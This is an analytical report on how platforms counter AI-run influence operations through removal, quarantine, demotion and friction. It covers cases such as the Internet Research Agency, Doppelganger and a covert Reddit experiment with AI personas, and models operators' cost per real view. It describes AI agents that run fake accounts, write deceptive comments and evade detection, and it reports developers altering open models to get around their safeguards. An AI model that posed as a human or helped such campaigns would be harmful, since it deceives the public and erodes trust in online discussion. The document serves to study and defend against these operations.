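# Removal, Quarantine, Demotion and Friction as Responses to Automated Influence Operations

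## What influence operations are and what platforms can do about them

An influence operation is an organized attempt to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. The organizers may pose as local citizens, run what looks like an independent news page, or operate hundreds of accounts that agree with one another. Gleicher (2019), in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, described the targets of his security team at Facebook as "coordinated campaigns that seek to manipulate public debate". A state broadcaster that argues its government's case under its own name is making propaganda, perhaps dishonest, but it isn't running an influence operation, because its audience can find out who is behind it. In an automated influence operation, software writes the content, runs the accounts, or does both.

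Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, prohibits what it calls coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), in which networks of accounts work together under false identities. Its current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, reserves the term for sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators try to evade detection or look authentic. The rule applies "agnostic of content or ideology", so a network of fake accounts can break it even by posting accurate news, and a person who posts a falsehood under her own name may break other rules but not this one. Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate, so CIB now covers some deception unrelated to politics. Because the offense is the deception, Meta has to establish who runs an account and how it connects to others, and the wording of the posts may be of little help.

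### The Internet Research Agency

The best-known case is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St. Petersburg that Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to the Kremlin, funded and directed. Its staff posed as Americans online before and after the 2016 US presidential election. The second volume of the US Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published in October 2019, describes how they worked, drawing on press interviews, leaked documents and a criminal indictment. In 2015 about 400 people worked 12-hour shifts in nearly 40 rooms. One of them, Ludmila Savchuk, had to write five political posts, ten nonpolitical posts and 150 to 200 comments on her colleagues' posts each shift. According to documents leaked in 2014, each blogger was expected to maintain six Facebook accounts and have 500 subscribers by the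 end of the first month. The nonpolitical posts, on subjects such as baking cakes or favorite songs, made the fake personas believable before they posted political messages.

The agency was part of a larger project with a budget of more than $1.25 million a month, but it spent only about $100,000 on Facebook advertisements in two years. Most of its output was ordinary free posts: 61,500 on Facebook, 116,000 on Instagram and 10.4 million on Twitter. Activity rose after the election, by 238% on Instagram and 59% on Facebook.

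Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen the agency's content over two years, but this is a count of potential viewers and doesn't measure the content's effect. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts that appeared in their feeds during the campaign. One percent of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts. In the last month before the vote, the average respondent's feed held about four posts a day from those accounts, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. Because it was an observational study of one platform, it cannot rule out small effects, and it has no bearing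 on the agency's work on Facebook and Instagram. Still, its results are a good reason not to treat the number of posts or accounts as a measure of influence. In the same data, 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian content in respondents' feeds, which suggests that closing those few accounts early would have removed most of that content.

### Four responses

Removal means deleting or suspending accounts, networks or whole communities. In the fall of 2017, platforms removed every known IRA account in the Senate committee's data. Removing a whole network of linked accounts at once is usually called a takedown, and takedowns soon became routine. Gleicher counted more than 50 in the year to October 2019, and Meta (2024) lists announcements of network removals for almost every month of 2020 and 2021.

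Quarantine leaves a community or account in place but cuts off the ways outsiders come across it. In 2022 Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums called subreddits, quarantined r/Russia, whose top posts defended the invasion of Ukraine. According to Engadget's *Reddit bans links to Russian state media across the entire site*, the forum no longer appeared in searches or recommendations, and visitors saw a warning. Reddit argued that quarantines make it hard for "coordinated disinformation attempts" to take root. The Washington Examiner's *Reddit restricts access to r/Russia subreddit due to misinformation* reports that the company also removed at least one of the forum's moderators.

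Demotion means ranking posts lower so that fewer people see them. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend?*, calls this "reduction" and criticizes public debate about moderation for focusing almost entirely on removal. According to Meta's *Inauthentic sharing*, Facebook demotes posts when someone pushes the same content through fake accounts or many seemingly independent Pages, a tactic that influence operations use.

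Friction is an added step, delay, limit or charge on opening accounts, posting, following or sharing, such as a phone-number check at sign-up. Design researchers use the word more broadly. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) counts the quarantine's warning screen as "design friction", along with the content warning that Instagram places before search results for hashtags that promote eating disorders. Unlike these warnings, which slow down readers, friction in the narrower sense slows down whoever produces or shares the material, and the small delays add up for an operator with thousands of accounts.

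| Response | What stays visible | Who is told | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Nothing from the account or community on that platform | The account holder, who can see it; sometimes the public, through a takedown announcement | Yes, if the platform reinstates the account |
| Quarantine | Everything, for people who go there directly and click through a warning | The moderators, by message; every visitor, by the warning | Yes; on Reddit, by an appeal with evidence of at least a month of changed moderation |
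| Demotion | The post itself, for people who look for it; it turns up less in feeds, search and recommendations | Often nobody; EU law requires a notice to the author | Yes, by a change in ranking, though an author who does not know of it cannot ask |
| Friction | Everything, though new posts and accounts may arrive more slowly | Everyone who meets the added step | Yes, when the platform drops the step |

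Leerssen's legal analysis, *An end to shadow banning?*, notes that people can see when a platform removes their posts or suspends their accounts, but may never detect a demotion. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons for any of these restrictions, including demotion, when the ground is illegal content or a breach of the platform's terms. These notices protect honest authors, but operators can also use them to learn which accounts the platform has noticed and which they need to replace.

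Platforms seldom tell people that they have been exposed to an influence operation. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia’s Use of Social Media* (2019) criticized social media companies for not consistently notifying people who had been exposed to fake accounts, though Twitter did notify about 1.4 million people in January 2018.

Platforms also combine the responses. Under one of its misinformation policies, Meta may reduce the distribution of an account that repeatedly shares certain falsehoods, limit its advertising, or remove it.

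### Operators and audience

Every influence operation involves operators, who run it, and an audience of real people they try to reach. Under its rule, Meta treats the two differently. It removes the fake accounts, Pages and groups that belong to the operation, but where the operators have joined or taken over an authentic community, it may remove them and let the community stay.

In practice the two groups are mixed together. Blacktivist, an IRA page on Facebook aimed at African Americans, drew 11.2 million engagements. Some Americans signed the agency's petitions, taught self-defense classes at its prompting or helped promote its rallies without knowing who was behind them. Eady and colleagues found that most people who saw Russian posts on Twitter did not follow the Russian accounts, but saw the posts because ordinary users they followed had retweeted them. By election day, retweets made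 up 75–80% of exposures. Much of the operation's reach therefore came from accounts that did not break rules against false identities.

The responses affect these groups differently. Removing a fake account stops the operator from using it, but also takes away a page its followers may have liked. Banning a forum mostly affects its members. Quarantining it keeps outsiders away but leaves the members alone. Demotion lets the operator keep working, but for a smaller audience. Friction adds a step that makes the operator's work harder, but honest users have to go through it too.

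Most studies of removal and quarantine concern forums full of real people who are attached to their communities. A member of a banned forum loses friends, a reputation and a daily habit. She may give up, behave better somewhere else, or follow the moderators to a new site. Reddit's use of quarantine relied on these attachments. *Reddit quarantined* (Copland, 2020) reproduces the company's message to the moderators of r/TheRedPill, a forum hostile to feminism. The moderators could appeal if they showed at least a month of "sustained, consistent enforcement" of changed moderation. Chandrasekharan and colleagues connect the policy to graduated sanctions, an idea from Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. Under graduated sanctions, penalties start out mild and grow with each offense, so people who want to stay have a reason to reform.

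When a platform closes an automated account, the operator loses its followers, its age and the price of a new one, but will treat this as a business expense and compare it with the expected return. A finding that banned users posted less or used fewer slurs after a ban reflects how people react to losing a place they cared about, so it is weak evidence about automated accounts, which have no such attachment. Findings about outsiders should transfer better, because newcomers find a forum through search, recommendations and what friends share, and those channels work the same way whether a person or a program wrote the posts.

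### What studies measure

Studies of these responses tend to measure the same few outcomes. Activity is the number of posts in a given period. New members are people who post in a community for the first time. Chandrasekharan and colleagues used the first 30 days of their data to identify existing members and counted anyone who appeared later as new. This method misses people who only read. Researchers measure hateful language by counting terms from a prepared list. Chandrasekharan and colleagues used about 1,300 misogynistic terms for r/TheRedPill and 100 racist ones for r/The_Donald, a forum of Donald Trump's supporters, then checked a sample by hand. Of 100 posts that contained a listed misogynistic term, 87 were misogynistic, and of 100 that contained a listed racist term, 82 were racist. Reach is how many people saw the material, or could have. Migration is the move of users or operators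 to another platform after a ban or restriction.

These outcomes are not equally useful for assessing responses to influence operations. Hateful language is a poor measure because careful operators avoid it. The IRA trained its staff to leave out crude and offensive wording that would put off a typical American reader, so a list of slurs would have missed much of their work. Activity is not very informative once posts take little effort to produce. Reach is closest to what a platform wants to reduce, but it is the hardest for outsiders to measure because the platform holds the data.

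Two research designs recur. An interrupted time series follows one community over time, fits the trend before the intervention, extends that trend forward, and compares it with what happened. Without the trend, a forum that was already shrinking would make any intervention look effective. Chandrasekharan and colleagues split the 180 days before and after each quarantine into ten-day windows and fitted, in essence, this model:

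log(expected posts in window t) = a + b·t + c·D

b is the existing trend, and D is 0 before the quarantine and 1 after it, so c captures the sudden change in level. For posts in r/TheRedPill, the estimate of c was −0.7418. Since e to the power −0.7418 is about 0.476, posting was roughly 52% below the earlier trend. The design fails if something else happened at the same moment, such as an election or a change to the whole site.

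Difference-in-differences deals with that problem by adding a comparison group. Suppose a forum falls from 1,000 posts a day to 500 after a quarantine, while similar forums that the platform left alone fall from 1,000 to 800. The estimated effect is −500 − (−200) = −300 posts a day. This estimate is correct only if both would have changed by the same amount without the quarantine. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand.

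Chandrasekharan and colleagues applied the same logic differently. For each quarantined forum, they picked 100 others in which many of its members also posted, ran the time-series model on each, and checked whether the quarantined forum's drop was extreme by comparison. Because these forums share members with the quarantined one, the quarantine can affect them too. Posting also fell in the comparison forums, by about 41% on average in one set and 20% in the other, and the researchers think the quarantines were a likely cause. If so, the comparison understates the quarantines' effect. It would have overstated the effect if displaced members had moved to those forums in large numbers.

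A takedown is harder to study with either design, because the known accounts stop posting and no one has a list of their replacements. Outside researchers kept finding IRA accounts after the 2017 suspensions, and the Senate committee conceded that neither it nor the companies knew the full scope of the activity. Measuring readers' exposure, as Eady and colleagues did, is better, but this also depends on someone having identified the accounts first.

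In 2016, rebuilding a lost persona took labor, because someone had to write the posts about cakes and music and work toward those 500 subscribers again. Operators in 2026 increasingly hand that work to AI agents, programs built on language models that can run an account with little human input. Posts then cost almost nothing to produce, and software can open a new account soon after a platform closes the old one. Under those conditions, which of the four responses still reduces how much of an operation's content real people see, and how much does it inconvenience honest users?

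## How AI-run operations work and what they pay for

How well removal, quarantine, demotion and friction work against an influence operation depends on which parts of the operation still cost money when software does the work. In most operations, the operators get accounts, build personas for them, write posts, coordinate the accounts, boost the posts so that strangers see them, and come back after a platform removes the accounts. The Internet Research Agency paid people to do nearly all of this. By 2026, software had taken over part of each stage in at least one operation, but few known operations had automated every stage.

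### The stages of an operation

Operators open accounts themselves, hijack other people's, or buy them ready-made, at prices that vary widely by platform and country. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network in France and Spain that promoted Russian interests to audiences in France and several African countries. Some of its fake profiles seem to have come from account farms, businesses that make accounts in bulk. Separately, Meta disabled about 575,000 Facebook accounts that a script had created in bursts, mostly in Pakistan, and that had barely been used since. Meta thinks the makers were letting the accounts age so that they would later pass for ordinary ones, and that one group probably made them for another to use. These accounts were meant for scammers, but a political campaign could use the same kind of supplier. Unused accounts are hard to catch because platforms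 look for suspicious behavior, and these accounts show hardly any.

A persona is the person or organization that an account pretends to be. Meta now regularly finds what it calls "full-stack synthetic personas", in which AI supplies the photograph, biography, videos and supporting documents. One Russian network invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, which was supposedly based in Israel and published an index of how sovereign each country was. Its invented analysts and former officials spoke to the camera in Instagram videos. The operators also placed research papers by invented authors on genuine academic hosting sites.

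AI has probably changed the writing stage most. Meta found generative AI in every influence network it described in the report, with uses ranging from a profile picture to systems that produced text, images and video automatically. A year earlier, it had been an occasional tactic of the best-funded groups. One network, which Meta linked to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria, ran news sites that looked local to the countries it targeted. It used language models to write original articles and scattered its political messages among them. The ordinary articles served the same purpose as the Internet Research Agency's posts about cakes, but took far less labor.

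Coordination means deciding which accounts post what, and when. Scripts have done a simple version of this for years. Some accounts in the Bulgarian network posted the same message within moments of one another, a pattern that platforms look for. An AI agent can write a different comment for each account and answer people who reply. People still do much of this work. The French and Spanish network relied on freelancers, probably working for Russians who wanted to hide the network's origin.

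To reach strangers, a post has to get into their feeds, and ranking systems favor posts that already draw comments and likes. An Israeli network that Meta removed in 2026 used AI to generate such comments. Meta believes the network was a business working for several clients. Its main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organizations and activists in countries from France to Gabon. Clusters of fake accounts posted AI-written comments that fitted each post, so that the main accounts looked popular, an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child".

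Removal seldom ends an operation. An Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan created reserve accounts so that its media brands would survive enforcement. Another network removed in 2026, three years after the Internet Research Agency closed, involved Russians whom investigators had earlier suspected of ties to the agency. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, stopped for more than a month in early 2026 and then returned. According to Meta, disruption "raises the cost of doing business for adversaries" but doesn't necessarily stop them for good.

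### How much agents did in 2026

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used AI agents in influence campaigns on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), the groups built the agents on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts and filled them with political posts. US officials told the Times that these were among the first cases of agents built on Chinese models handling every stage of a campaign, and that developers had altered the models to get around safeguards. The Times described the campaigns as relatively crude, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026). Investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian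 campaigns to state-backed groups and the Israeli ones to two private companies.

Signs of this appeared a year earlier, when Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported on leaked documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

One of the Israeli companies was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm whose founders had worked for the spyware maker NSO Group. Its agents ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. Co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and that only about 1,000 worked. The agents used the accounts to comment on posts and boost engagement, and he said they weren't very successful. He described the project as defensive research into how people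 could misuse models with weak safeguards, and said the company doesn't run influence campaigns, so he has a reason to play down the results. The failure rate among the accounts is more informative, because it means IntelEye paid for about ten accounts to get one that worked.

The Iranian campaign in the Times report is very likely the same network that Meta had removed and described in August. In both descriptions, Iranian operators posed as Americans in big cities, posted memes and anti-Republican views, and tagged journalists and politicians. The follower counts also match. The Express Tribune reports nearly 80,000 for the campaign, and Meta reports about 79,400 for the network's 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts.

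The two sources differ on how much AI was involved. The officials who spoke to the Times included the campaign among those that agents ran almost from start to finish. Meta describes human operators who managed fake accounts and used AI for some of the content. It also says it has not yet seen threat actors deploy agentic AI "extensively at scale". These claims may be compatible. Meta sees what accounts do on its own platforms and may not be able to tell whether a person or a program was giving the instructions. The intelligence agencies may have had evidence from the operators' side. The officials were also describing several campaigns together, and the Iranian one may have been less automated than the rest. It seems safe to conclude that AI made some of the posts and that nobody outside the investigations knows how much else it did.

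The network's 31 Instagram accounts averaged at least 2,500 followers each. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the campaign had "moderate" reach and "meaningful but limited" engagement (*Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*). The operators proposed joint posts to prominent politicians and news outlets, but none accepted.

Meta's figures make it possible to compare this network with others from the same report.

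| Origin and main audience | Facebook accounts / Pages / Instagram accounts | Followers on Pages / Instagram | Spending on ads | Known use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Spain; France and African countries | 8 / 24 / 6 | 184,200 / 5,400 | $21,400 | Some, not described |
| Israel; several countries | 215 / 4 / 1,044 | 32,500 / 248,000 | $100 | Automated comments on its own posts |
| Iran; United States | 4 / 0 / 31 | none / 79,400 | None reported | Some posts, including memes |
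| Iran; Azerbaijan | 15 / 7 / 96 | 23,600 / 77,200 | None reported | Images and video characters |
| Russia (Burke Institute); France and other Western countries | 7 / 9 / 8 | 200 / 200 | $6,400 | Photos, videos, biographies and research papers |

The Burke Institute had the most elaborate AI personas and almost no followers. The French and Spanish network used an older method, paying for patriotic advertisements to attract followers and then putting political posts in their feeds. The advertisements cost about 12 cents per Page follower if they brought in all of them. The table shows no sign that more AI brought more followers, though five networks are too few to establish a pattern and some of the followers may be fake.

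Some operators still prefer to pay people. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation that set up a fake research center in Latin America and recruited local staff, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT, but much of what the center published was original research by the staff.

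### The Zurich experiment

Some of the best evidence on whether people notice AI accounts comes from an experiment its subjects didn't know about. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum had 3.8 million members, according to a news report by Ho (2025). The project ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* by the programmer Willison.

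Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces the moderators' statement, which lists some of the personas. One account claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counselor who specialized in abuse, and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. AI wrote all the comments, and the researchers read each one before it was posted.

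According to the news site The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 "deltas", about one for every 13 comments. A delta is a symbol that the person who started a discussion gives to a comment that changed or seriously challenged their view.

Reddit's systems caught many of the accounts, but its users caught none. Ho reports that the researchers launched 34 accounts and that 21 of them were under a shadow ban within two weeks, which left 13. A shadow ban hides an account's posts from other people without telling its owner. If the 13 survivors lasted the full 120 days or so, the average account life was at most about 55 days:

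(21 × 14 + 13 × 120) / 34 ≈ 55

Few accounts lasted close to 55 days, though. Most disappeared early, and the rest may have continued until the experiment ended. The surviving accounts also posted little. Ho gives a rate of 10 to 15 posts a day, apparently for all the accounts together, or about one per account. Posting little may have helped them avoid detection, but the experiment had no busier accounts for comparison.

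According to the researchers, no forum user ever suggested that AI might have written the comments. The moderators found out because the team told them. Reddit has since suspended the accounts, and the moderators have complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, argued that the study had harmed the forum because its members now have to wonder whether they are talking to bots. An influence operation can do that kind of damage without changing anyone's political opinions.

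The deltas are weaker evidence of persuasion than they look. People who post on r/changemyview have asked for counterarguments and will almost certainly read the replies, unlike users who come across a political meme in their feed. A delta shows that someone was willing to concede a point that day, but nobody checked whether they still held the new view a month later.

### AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026) that current operations are an early version of something more dangerous. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to people and platforms, need very little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

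Schroeder and colleagues start from the Internet Research Agency's weak results on Twitter in 2016. They think these illustrate how costly and slow human staff are, although they don't claim that this was the only reason for the results. AI agents work around the clock. One operator could run thousands of personas that find vulnerable communities, adopt their slang, and test many versions of a message to see which gets the best response. The personas would not need good arguments, because people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Many apparently independent accounts could make a fringe position look like common sense, and real people who then repeat it would add to its apparent support.

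Schroeder and colleagues expect these harms mainly where ranking systems and advertising markets reward coordinated messages. They mention trends that could reduce the harms, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets. They also note that platforms lose money if users leave in disgust, which gives companies some reason to act, though probably only as much as it takes to keep people engaged.

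There are two places where I would expect the argument to meet resistance.

Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms of AI agents to evade systems that look for suspiciously similar accounts, because the agents can vary their wording and timing. Meta reports that behavioral signals, meaning traces of how accounts act and connect, still work against operations that use AI, and that it found all the networks in its 2026 report through such signals, technical indicators and network analysis. But Meta can only report on the networks it found, so its results are reassuring about ordinary operators but provide little evidence about the best ones.

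The other is persuasion. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had adopted generative AI, and Schroeder and colleagues cite their work as evidence that such tools can increase output without reducing credibility. But producing more credible text does not necessarily change votes. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but considers their influence on public opinion an open question. Eady and colleagues' study of Twitter users found no meaningful effect in 2016, and no comparable study of an agent-run campaign has settled whether this has changed.

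Since some attacks will get through, Schroeder and colleagues want defenses to make manipulation more complicated, more expensive and easier to discover. The expense that each response adds can be roughly estimated.

### The cost of a real view

Suppose an operator pays c for a working account to replace one that a platform has removed. The account lasts L days and publishes n posts a day, real people view each post v times on average, and each post costs g to produce. Over its life the account publishes L·n posts, which get L·n·v real views. The operator spends c on the account and g·L·n on the posts. Dividing the spending by the views gives K, the cost per real view:

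K = (c + g·L·n) / (L·n·v) = c/(L·n·v) + g/v

The term c/(L·n·v) is the cost of the account spread over all the views it ever gets, and g/v is the cost of the content per view.

In the formula, removal shortens L, quarantine and demotion lower v, friction on posting lowers n, and friction on opening accounts raises c. Because c should include the cost of accounts that never work, its replacement cost was about ten times the price of one account if IntelEye's figures are right.

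The numbers below are illustrative. Let c = $1, L = 30, n = 20 and v = 5, so an account gets 3,000 real views in its lifetime. A post costs $0.50 when a person writes it and $0.001 when a model does. The table gives K for these values and after a tenfold change in each of c, L, n and v.

| Change | K, written by hand | K, written by a model | A million views, written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
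| None | $0.1003 | $0.00053 | $533 |
| Account life falls from 30 days to 3 | $0.1033 | $0.00353 | $3,533 |
| Posts fall from 20 a day to 2 | $0.1033 | $0.00353 | $3,533 |
| Replacement cost rises from $1 to $10 | $0.1033 | $0.00353 | $3,533 |
| Real views fall from 5 a post to 0.5 | $1.0033 | $0.00533 | $5,333 |

When people write the posts, the account is about 0.3% of the cost, and almost all the rest is writing. A platform that closes accounts ten times faster raises the operator's cost, K, by only 3%. When a model writes the posts, the total is much smaller and the account makes up more than 60% of it, so the same policy multiplies K by about 6.6. Removal therefore raises the operator's cost by a larger proportion when content is cheap.

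Even after the tenfold cut in account life, a million views cost the model-run operation only about $3,500, compared with about $100,000 for the hand-written operation before the platform did anything. Removal alone would raise the model-run operation's cost to that level only if the platform closed each account in about 2.4 hours, after two posts. Higher account prices alone would do the same only if c reached about $300.

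A fall in v works differently because v divides both terms. If real views fall tenfold, K rises tenfold, whatever the operator pays for accounts and content. This advantage over removal is large when content is expensive and shrinks as content gets cheaper. If posts were free, the g/v term would be zero, and a tenfold cut in any one of L, n or v would multiply K by ten.

In the formula, posting less often to avoid detection also raises K, unless the quieter accounts last much longer or each post gets more views. An account that posts once a day, as the Zurich accounts did on average, has to survive 20 times as long as one that posts 20 times a day to spread its purchase price over as many posts. With n = 1 and the other model-run values unchanged, K is about $0.0069, nearly 13 times the baseline.

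Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) modeled an operator who used a language model to draft posts and people to check them. The model saved money even if only about a quarter of its drafts were usable, and a highly reliable one could cut the cost of content by up to 70%. In the example here, a 70% saving would lower g from $0.50 to $0.15 and K to about $0.030, and a tenfold cut in account life would then raise K by 10%. The Zurich team worked this way, with a person reading every comment. An agent that posts without review removes most of the remaining labor, which is why the illustrative figure for 2026 is so much lower. Musser also found that monitoring the users of commercial models would impose little cost on propagandists if they could switch to open ones, and the campaigns in the Times report used open Chinese models.

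The example so far assumes five views per post regardless of the account's age. This favors the operator, because new accounts usually have few followers. Suppose instead that views per post rise in proportion to the account's age, from zero to ten on day 30, which still averages five over the 30 days. Lifetime views are then proportional to L squared, so halving the account's life cuts them to a quarter. Shortening it from 30 days to 3 reduces them from 3,000 to 30. For the model-run operation, K rises to about $0.035, or $35,000 per million views, ten times as much as when views per post stay constant.

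The effect of removal depends heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth. The Internet Research Agency's target of 500 subscribers in the first month and the habit of keeping aged accounts in reserve both suggest that age has value. But an operator can age an account simply by leaving it idle, while followers usually come from weeks of posting. Early removal should therefore hurt operators most when they depend on followers, and much less when they comment under other people's popular posts, as IntelEye's agents did.

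### What the formula leaves out

K is an average, so it may not reflect the accounts that matter most. On Twitter in 2016, a tiny share of the Russian accounts supplied most of the Russian posts that people saw. If a platform closes a thousand accounts that nobody reads, the average account life falls sharply but the operation loses almost nothing. Closing one popular account early could hurt the operation more.

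The formula also omits spending on staff, software and concealment. Accounts that exist only to boost others, like the "child" accounts in the Israeli network, add to the cost without adding views. If every main account needed ten such accounts with the same price and lifespan, the effective c would be 11 times as high. A platform that finds one account may also trace its links to the rest and close them all on the same day, which makes L shorter for a large, tightly connected network than for a few separate accounts.

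States can afford a much higher K than the one in the example. At $3,500 per million views, the $1.25 million a month that funded the Internet Research Agency's project would buy over 350 million views a month, nearly three times the number of people Facebook estimated the agency may have reached over two years. An increase in K would affect a private company with paying clients, or a single activist, sooner.

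People's attention is limited, so no operator could buy that many views at a constant price. Even just before the 2016 election, Russian posts were a small fraction of what respondents in the Twitter study had in their feeds. An operation's posts compete with each other and with everything else in the feed, so v should fall as n grows. If many operations flood the same platform, v falls for all of them and for honest users.

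Finally, if only a fraction p of views change somebody's opinion, the cost per changed opinion is K/p. At the model-run baseline of $0.00053 per view, that is about $53 if one view in 100,000 succeeds and $5,300 if one in 10 million does. The Zurich experiment and the Twitter study suggest very different values of p, but neither measured it for an ordinary feed in 2026.

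## Removing accounts and networks

How much removal disrupts an influence operation depends on how quickly the platform finds the accounts and how quickly the operator replaces them. Platforms close many fake accounts automatically, but they usually try to map an influence operation's whole network before removing it, because a few surviving accounts can help the operation rebuild its audience.

### How a takedown works

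An investigation begins with a lead, which may come from the platform's own systems or from outsiders. Meta found the network behind the fake Burke Institute through information from OpenAI, which had banned the ChatGPT accounts that helped build it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group.

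Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an Iranian network whose operators created dozens of fake American personas on X in 2024 and had them share one another's posts. The operators later expanded to Instagram, where Meta found them while investigating suspicious activity in the region. Some accounts were "creators" with detailed life stories, including an American political scientist with a PhD and an Albanian cartoonist. A larger group of simpler "amplifiers" liked and commented on the creators' posts.

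To link accounts, investigators look for things that supposedly unrelated people shouldn't have in common, such as devices, internet addresses, or a habit of commenting on the same posts. The Iranians had used clean devices and proxy servers, which hide a user's location, but Meta connected their accounts by combining technical traces with patterns of behavior. It doesn't describe the patterns, presumably to avoid helping operators evade detection. In another case, Anthropic reports that about 70 news sites that looked independent all ran from a single hosting setup. On one day in September 2025, they published nearly identical articles about Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes.

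Attribution, or working out who is responsible, often rests on weaker evidence. DiResta (2026), who spent years analyzing takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, notes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that login records may convince a platform that a network operates from China without showing who runs it or whether the government directs it. Meta can still remove the accounts because its rule covers the deception. In the Iranian case, Meta said only that it had found links to individuals in Iran.

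Meta removed 8 Facebook accounts, 2 Pages and 294 Instagram accounts. About 41,000 accounts followed the Instagram profiles, but Meta describes engagement from real communities as negligible, so the followers were mostly fake or not paying attention.

After a removal, Meta publishes technical indicators such as web domains, gives vetted researchers access to the removed posts, and passes leads to other companies. Governments can take steps that platforms can't. The US Justice Department (2024) announced in July that it had seized two domain names and searched 968 X accounts belonging to an AI-assisted Russian bot farm. X suspended the remaining accounts, and American, Canadian and Dutch agencies published a description of the software so that other platforms could look for it.

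The last step is to watch for recidivism, the return of removed operators with new accounts. The takedown destroyed the work the Iranian operators had put into their personas, but they came back quickly with worse accounts. The new accounts had no elaborate personas and did little except comment. Some joined arguments about protests inside Iran, while others posed as Americans and sat idle, probably in reserve. Meta's automated systems caught some of the accounts, and its investigators removed the others they could link to the operators.

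### Doppelganger, 2022 to 2026

*Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) traces Doppelganger to a group of companies affiliated with the Russian government. From 2022, the companies imitated news websites, including The Washington Post's, and used social media to send readers to Russian propaganda. They tracked how real users reacted and adjusted their advertisements in response. In one campaign, the operators had instructions to post 50,000 comments a month in 20 regions of Ukraine, with a monthly goal of 10 million engagements.

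Meta says the operation had become much cruder on its platforms by late 2024. It submitted large numbers of ads, mostly aimed at Germany, France and Israel, that placed a little text over an image and linked to nothing. Meta calls them "memes to nowhere" and says its automated systems typically block them before anyone sees them.

In late January 2026 the daily activity suddenly stopped. It resumed in March with the same kind of ad, now aimed at Hungary before its election. The ads accused the opposition party Tisza of shady deals with Brussels. Meta says it detected and removed the accounts involved before the vote. In late May the operation again targeted France and Germany, but not Israel.

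Meanwhile two of the organizations behind Doppelganger had started smaller campaigns that put more effort into looking real. They were the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian IT and public relations company, and ANO Dialog, which the Moscow city government founded in 2019. Their fake brands included local news outlets and a research institute that ran opinion polls with leading questions, then advertised the results as statistics.

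| Organizer | Audience | Facebook accounts / Pages / Instagram accounts | Followers on Pages / Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDA | EU and Ukraine | 10 / 7 / 4 | 1,300 / not given |
| ANO Dialog | Armenia and Armenians abroad | 25 / 13 / 13 | 9,600 / 10,400 |
| ANO Dialog and a Russian PR firm | Moldova, US, Ukraine and several African countries | 69 / 58 / 14 | 8,000 / 900 |

On Meta's evidence, removal worked against the ads, since people can't be persuaded by ads they never see. But the organizations kept submitting them and also shifted toward methods that are harder to block, an example of displacement. The new campaigns attracted relatively few followers, about 30,000 in total, compared with 184,200 on the Pages of the French and Spanish network in the same report. Another Russian network, which Meta doesn't tie to Doppelganger, had 15,200 Page followers and had spent $1,400 on ads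 when Meta removed it before the Hungarian election.

Doppelganger may keep submitting ads that almost nobody sees because its contractors report output to a client and earn the same whether or not people read the posts. The monthly quota of comments in Ukraine suggests this kind of arrangement. If so, raising Doppelganger's cost per real view would do little to discourage it, and Meta can expect to keep blocking the ads for as long as the client pays.

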